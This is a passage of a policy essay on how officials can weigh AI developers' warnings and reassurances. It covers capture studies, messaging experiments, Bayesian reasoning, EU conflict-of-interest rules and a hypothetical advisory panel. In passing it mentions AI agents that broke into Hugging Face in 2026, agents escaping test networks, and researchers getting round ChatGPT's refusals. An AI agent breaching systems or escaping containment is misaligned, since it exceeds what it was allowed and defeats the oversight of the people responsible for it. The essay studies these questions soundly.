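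The other 25 came from a collection that the researchers and their colleagues had gathered while discussing regulatory capture. For the 75, the team searched for articles on AI policy, kept only those from Reuters, filtered the headlines for words such as "openai", "musk" and "antitrust", and chose relevant ones by hand before sampling. The two sets gave quite different results.

| | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
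|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with moves between government and companies | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the claim that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

Lobbying appeared often in articles saved by people worried about capture, and rarely in Reuters' reports on summits and laws. A different mix of the two sets would have changed the total of 249, even if the companies had behaved exactly the same way.

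Counts of news reports also depend on how much reporters find out. Suppose companies hold 100 private meetings with officials in one country and ten in another. If reporters learn of two in the first country and eight in the second, the second will appear to have had four times as many meetings. Even a complete list of meetings would not show how often officials refused what the companies wanted. To measure capture, a researcher would need to start from a set of government decisions, including those that went against the companies, and find out how often company influence made them worse.

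The coding required a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35. Discussing their differences was a reasonable way to reach a final list, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

One of the mechanisms is "government adopting industry framing", which Birhane and colleagues define as repeating or only considering industry positions while diminishing others. That label would apply equally to an official whom a company had persuaded and to one who had opposed regulation for 20 years and had never met a lobbyist.

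The most useful part of the study for AI risk may be its list of the 11 arguments that accompanied the mechanisms. The list includes national interest, competitiveness, inconsistent rules and self-regulation, but not human extinction. The articles date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't reflect the warnings of 2026. Still, they don't support the idea that developers mainly used fear of extinction to win over regulators.

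### Experiments on audiences

An experimenter can avoid the problem of July 2026 by randomly choosing which participants read a warning. An outside event should then affect all the groups equally.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that extinction framing distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research programme on digitalisation. Participants saw different accounts of AI's risks and then reported their concerns. Those who saw warnings about extinction became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Hoes said there were 10,800 participants in total, in a post quoted by the LessWrong essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

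The essay concludes that the complaint about distraction "simply is not true". For individual readers, that is a fair reading of a large study. Hoes herself was a little more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. But critics are often talking about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. For example, if a committee has time for ten hearings and spends six on extinction, only four are left for other subjects, even if its members care as much about discrimination as before.

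Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States, using 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

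Having people choose between messages ranks them clearly, but it can't show that the lowest message has no effect. Someone who would sign a petition about either jobs or extinction still has to rank one below the other. Each theme also had only three messages, so the wording of one could greatly affect the theme's result. A single odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. Existential risk did badly in most groups, but the abstract's claim that it was the lowest theme "across all demographics" is overstated, because it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to find out what works. They were looking for messages to use and did not test who should deliver them.

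The survey is discouraging for executives who wish to alarm the public, but it took place nine months before the break-in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, which happened to fall before and after the public learned the full story. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, held on 28 and 29 July just as the staff letter came out, they heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

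For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three executives with a simple account of the break-in. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made what had looked like conjecture seem real. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Much of the public had apparently missed a story that dominated discussion among AI specialists for weeks.

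This is the most direct comparison of executives' warnings with an event, but it is weak. Engagious gives no figures for the effect or the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding a line admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. No participant heard about the warnings and the break-in together, which is how the news presented them. The comparison also matters less for policy because first-round participants supported the six proposed government measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Persuading them about extinction might therefore not have added much support.

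Live events can change minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The surveys were so close together that outside news is unlikely to explain the rise. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, and its median estimate was already 50 per cent beforehand, so a sceptical senator might react quite differently.

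None of these studies shows whether the speaker's employer makes a difference. The closest is a Chinese experiment from April 2026, in which Zhang showed 635 adults an invented social media post about a risk from AI (*Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Each participant was randomly assigned a post about a visible or an invisible risk, attributed to an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. After viewing it for 40 seconds, participants rated its credibility, their fear of AI and their trust in AI and in science. The published record contains the design and raw data but no findings.

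The experiment used 12 versions of the post, combining six sources with two kinds of risk. With about 53 people for each version, it could miss small differences between sources. "AI company" is also a broader label than "frontier developer", and trust in companies, scientists and government may differ between China and the United States.

A version for the American debate could give three groups an identically worded warning, attributed to a current OpenAI researcher in one group, a former one in another and a university professor in the third. Half of each group would first read about the break-in. Asking participants how worried they are and which rules they support would show whether worry turns into demand for particular rules. Testing legislators' aides would be more informative than testing the general public, but there are far fewer of them and they may be reluctant to take part.

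## Judging how far to rely on what developers' staff say

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, critics often reply that the warning is good for business. Officials who dismiss the warning for that reason may ignore a real danger, but if they trust the executive, they may end up writing the rules his company wanted. They can find out what he stands to gain, what his lobbyists are asking for, and whether anyone outside the company can check what he says, though they can't see what he privately believes.

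### How warnings could serve the companies

Talk of extinction suggests that a product is enormously powerful, which attracts publicity and investors, according to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023). Such talk also gives executives a leading place in discussions about regulation, and lets companies call for rules on systems that might end the world while avoiding both rules on less powerful ones and awkward questions about copyright and surveillance.

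Kayser-Bril contrasts AI executives with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have stopped asking for more evidence and instead talk about future catastrophes, which make discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and which only the makers of AI appear able to prevent. He adds that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 observed one. Elon Musk, for example, announced xAI that July.

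*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a similar complaint to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, prominent critics of the technology industry. They think stories about an AI takeover distract from the economic and computing power that a few companies already hold.

Stigler's older argument that strict rules protect established firms also has a version for AI safety. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, uses the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, named after the Baptists who supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons and the bootleggers who welcomed the bans because they profited from selling it illegally. The institute casts campaigners for AI safety as the Baptists. The bootleggers would then be developers who profit from the rules the campaigners want.

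*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thomas Metcalf's article in *AI & Society* (2025) on why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. The technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These conditions would help a company that wanted weak rules as much as one that wanted strict ones, so they are a reason for caution about all company advice, including reassurances about risk.

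### Replies to the critics

Some leaders said they feared AI before they had a product to advertise. The Future of Life Institute has collected their statements, including Musk's description of AI in 2014 as humanity's "biggest existential threat" and Sam Altman's remark in 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". The early dates make it unlikely that these men invented the fear to sell chatbots, but they may still have found it useful, for example in recruiting researchers who shared it.

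Altman's later statements fit badly with the theory that warnings about AI risk are advertising. By 2025, when OpenAI had far more to sell, he had become more optimistic and wrote that living through the coming changes would feel "impressive but manageable". He returned to grave warnings in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Academics without company posts, such as Yoshua Bengio, share the staff's fears about AI, so those fears aren't just a company invention. But academics sometimes have company ties that they don't disclose. Critics can also accept that the fears are sincere and still say that they benefit the companies. *Views on AI aren't binary* includes the argument that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests.

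Company leaders also disagree with one another about AI risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about an existential threat "complete B.S." in 2024, and Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta focused more on "the types of risks that we see today". If warning about existential risk were good advertising, Meta would have had a reason to do it too.

Critics can answer that Meta had a different product to protect. It let anyone download its models, and a developer can't recall a downloaded model, so rules on extreme risks could have hurt Meta more than its rivals. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, report that an alliance including Meta sought exceptions for open models in the broader Californian bill. But if companies can gain both from warning and from dismissing warnings, the theory no longer predicts what their leaders will say. It also doesn't easily explain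 why leaders within Google differ. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI could be "terribly destructive", while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

The claim about distraction can be partly tested. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on individual readers in their experiments, though committees might behave differently. As evidence of an effect on institutions, Kayser-Bril says that Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in September 2023 and pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act "a few months later". But Birhane and colleagues date her explicit support for deregulation to October 2025, and much else could have changed her mind in those two years.

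*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors. This concession is more believable because the paper opposes a central AI regulator, and a long record of such lobbying would have helped its case. Still, past decades may be a poor guide to a company whose chief executive asked Congress to introduce licensing.

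Warnings can also lead to rules that no developer would want. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would outlaw what several developers are trying to build.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge's main argument is about the tools that companies use to make AI safer, such as tests for dangerous abilities, rather than about extinction warnings. Companies promise to take extra precautions if a model crosses a threshold in these tests, which they describe as rigorous. But when lawmakers propose binding rules, companies describe the science of testing as young. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about the Californian bill in 2024 that this "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

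Amodei asked for time to develop better evidence, much as the cigarette companies did, so Kayser-Bril is wrong to say that AI executives have dropped that strategy. They can both warn about the distant future and ask for more research on the rules they face now.

Both descriptions of the tests could be honest. A test may be good enough for deciding when a company should be careful but too crude for deciding whether the company has broken the law. But a company that thinks its tests are too uncertain for legislation should be equally modest when it cites them to reassure the public.

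Yew and Judge argue that a safety measure can also steer officials towards voluntary standards. A test can do that and still detect a dangerous model. They do not argue that such tools are necessarily ineffective or that companies necessarily misdescribe them.

### Why an interested speaker can still be right

A speaker's interest affects how much listeners can learn from a statement, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, the developer's chief executive will issue a warning with 90 per cent probability. If it isn't, he will still issue one with 60 per cent probability, because warnings attract attention. After hearing a warning, the official should put the chance of danger at:

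(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

The warning is weak evidence, but it still raises the probability that the model is dangerous. Ignoring it would be a mistake, and treating it as a sign that the model is safe would be a bigger one. If the same executive issued no warning, the probability would fall to about 6 per cent, because he so rarely stays quiet. If an executive gains from reassuring people, perhaps because he wants to sell the model to hospitals, a warning from him would be stronger evidence than a reassurance.

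### Four questions for warnings and reassurances

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real executive, but a journalist or official can ask four questions that help to estimate them.

- What does the speaker gain or lose by saying this? The answer should include shares, jobs and publicity as well as the effect on the speaker's employer.
- Do the public words match the lobbying? Someone has to compare speeches with written submissions, meeting records and proposed amendments, and check the dates.
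- Can outsiders check the claim? They may be able to test the model themselves, read the records or ask a rival developer.
- Is the claim about a technical fact or about policy? "The agent left its test network in three of 100 trials" is a technical claim, and the engineer who ran the trials knows more about it than anyone else. "Only licensed companies should train such agents" is a view about policy, on which she has no special authority.

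Altman's statements in 2023 are an example of how to apply these questions. On 16 May he told the US Senat​e that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licences. Five weeks later, Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had sent European officials a seven-page paper in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that brings strict legal duties. It also wanted to keep some uses out of that category, such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

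The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave their developers a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that policy-makers had requested the paper, and that both the Act and the company's public statements about AI's capabilities had moved on since. (Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so the outcome doesn't show what OpenAI achieved by itself.)

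The mismatch is smaller than Perrigo's headline suggests. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT. Altman wanted licences for the most powerful systems, which is consistent with thinking that GPT-3 didn't belong in the high-risk category. His testimony is harder to reconcile with what he told reporters in London that same month, that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He then withdrew the threat.

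The clearest reversal came two years later, when Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A licence is a form of government approval. He may have changed his mind or adapted to a government that disliked regulation. Either way, a senator who had drafted a licensing bill in 2023 because the industry seemed to want one would have lost the bill's best-known supporter.

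At a meeting on 31 March 2023, OpenAI also reassured Commission officials that ChatGPT's instructions could be adjusted so that it refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. Outsiders could check this claim, and Perrigo reports that researchers had found ways to get round the chatbot's refusals.

The same questions apply to employees who warn at a cost to themselves, such as Jacob Coxon, who gave up his shares when he left Anthropic.

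| Question | Altman's call for licences, 2023 | OpenAI's reassurance about ChatGPT, 2023 | Coxon's warning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss | Costs for OpenAI, possibly heavier ones for small rivals | Might win lighter rules | Lost shares and a job, gained attention |
| Words and lobbying | Partly matched, then reversed in 2025 | Matched | Similar message online and under oath |
| Outside check | Little to check, since it was a proposal | Possible, and the safeguard proved incomplete | Not possible for the forecast, only for the reasons behind it |
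| Fact or policy | Policy | Technical fact | Forecast, with advice to slow down |

### When the answers conflict

Coxon's warning involved personal sacrifice but is hard to check, while OpenAI's reassurance is easier to check but involved little sacrifice. In such cases, whether the claim holds up when checked should count for more, because a check works whatever the speaker's motive. Personal sacrifice is good evidence that a speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be mistaken.

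A warning from one employee who resigns to give it is weaker evidence than it seems if the company is large. Suppose again that the chance that the model is dangerous is 20 per cent. Each employee has a 3 per cent chance of resigning and warning the public if it is dangerous, and a 0.3 per cent chance if it isn't. If the official had picked one employee in advance and that person then resigned, the chance of danger would rise to 71 per cent. But in a company with 1,000 such employees, all deciding independently, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one resignation even if the model were safe. Learning only that somebody had resigned would therefore raise the chance of danger from 20 to just 21 per cent.

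The official should therefore ask how many people resigned. In this example, about 30 would resign if the model were dangerous, and about three if it were safe. The employees' roles matter too, because ten resignations from the team that tests the model would be more worrying than ten spread across the company.

The questions can also count against honest speakers. An employee who wants outsiders to check a warning may have to reveal confidential records, and could be sued as well as fired for it. Comparing old and new statements flags opportunists, but also people who changed their minds because of new evidence. An executive who played down the risks in 2025 and warned about them after the break-in of July 2026 might be either. Knowing whether the company's lobbying changed along with the executive's speeches would help to tell which.

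### Rules on conflicts of interest

Officials who have to judge every speaker separately will misjudge some, but institutions can make the job easier with rules on conflicts of interest. The EU has detailed ones for the scientific panel that advises the AI Act's enforcers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare other interests, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations with their CVs. The AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks these rules.

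An earlier draft would have barred experts with any conflict of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). That rule might have excluded most people who know the subject well, even though it sounds safer.

The final rule is still strict about current jobs but much less so about past ones. Former staff can join, and one member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. The rule also refers to the expert's own contracts, so it doesn't clearly cover a researcher whose institute tests models for a developer. The public has to rely on the declarations for ties like these.

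The European Commission filled all 60 places on the panel in June 2026, mostly with academics. On 9 October it called a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Companies have no seats on the panel, but industry is represented on a separate Advisory Forum. The panel can question companies and other interested parties at hearings, and the Commission must publish the hearings' participants and conclusions.

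The *International AI Safety Report* limits influence by keeping the role of writer separate from the roles of adviser and reviewer. An arrangement like this would let a developer's engineer correct a technical mistake without deciding what the report concludes. It doesn't replace a rule on conflicts of interest, because writers can have conflicts too.

### What other safeguards cost

Declarations of interest are easy to make, but readers still have to work out how much each tie matters. A balanced panel leaves less to readers' judgement, but someone has to decide what to balance. A panel balanced by employer, with three company employees and three academics, might still be drawn from one community whose members all fear the same thing. If the panel is balanced by opinion instead, a fringe view could get as many seats as a well-supported one.

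If officials hold separate sessions for technical facts and policy advice, they can use an engineer's knowledge without asking her what the law should be. Facts and advice are hard to separate, though, because a witness frames the problem by choosing which facts to mention. An engineer who describes ten attacks by foreign hackers but omits an escape by her own company's model can mislead the panel without saying anything false.

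Publishing submissions lets outsiders compare a company's speeches with its requests, but only if the submissions appear before the decision is made. Perrigo obtained OpenAI's 2022 paper through a freedom of information request and published it six days after the European Parliament had voted. Tran and colleagues also had to use such a request to get 146 comments for their study of American consultations. If companies know their submissions will be published, they may leave out trade secrets and security weaknesses, or save their real arguments for private meetings.

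Agencies' citations to public comments don't show which arguments worked. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 US federal rules, in which about two-thirds of these citations came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected.

Staff are more likely to give warnings if they are protected from punishment for speaking out. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers to punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it doesn't give them the same protection when they talk to a newspaper. Wider protection would let the public hear more, but it could also expose details that help criminals attack a model. And if staff no longer risk anything by speaking out, listeners can't treat that risk as a sign of sincerity, so officials would need the means to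 check more claims.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and funding AI research independently of industry. This would cost much more than a disclosure form, but officials with their own experts wouldn't have to rely so heavily on anyone's good faith.

### A panel of six

Suppose that, after a breach like the invented one at the hospital, the health ministry appoints six people to advise on rules for testing AI agents and has to decide whom to exclude.

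| Member | Exclude current staff and contractors of developers | Exclude anyone with a known tie to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who tests agents at a frontier developer | Out | Out |
| Former developer researcher who still owns shares | In, with the shares declared | Out |
| Professor whose university receives free computing from a developer | Probably in, with the computing declared | Out |
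| Head of computer security at a hospital | In | In |
| Privacy lawyer | In | In |
| Patients' representative | In | In |

The broad rule removes half the panel, including everyone who has built or studied such agents, and still leaves members with an interest in the outcome. The hospital's head of security, for example, may prefer to blame the developer because the alternative is to blame hospitals.

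The ministry is considering requiring developers to stop a test whenever the agent contacts an outside computer. The engineer says that agents do this thousands of times a day to download ordinary software, so the requirement would stop nearly every test and lead developers to release models after less testing. The three people left under the broad rule probably wouldn't know this. The former researcher, who could be consulted under the narrow rule, might know it, but only from the systems in use when he left.

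The engineer's employer would also save money if the ministry dropped the rule, so the panel shouldn't simply take her word. It can keep the other five members and call her as a witness. She answers technical questions at a public session, leaves before the panel discusses what to recommend, and later comments in writing on factual errors in the draft. The ministry publishes her comments. The panel puts the same questions to an engineer at a rival developer and asks both companies for logs showing how often their agents contacted outside computers.

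This arrangement keeps most of her knowledge. But the five members may misunderstand something she could have cleared up on the spot, and they won't think to ask about problems they have never heard of.

Her company may also refuse to hand over the logs. Under the EU's rules, a third of the scientific panel's members can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider of a general-purpose model. Under a similar rule, two of the five could make such a request here. But the EU's AI Office can turn down requests it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, and it must take trade secrets into account. If a request for the logs failed on those grounds, the five would have to make their recommendation without knowing whether the engineer was right.
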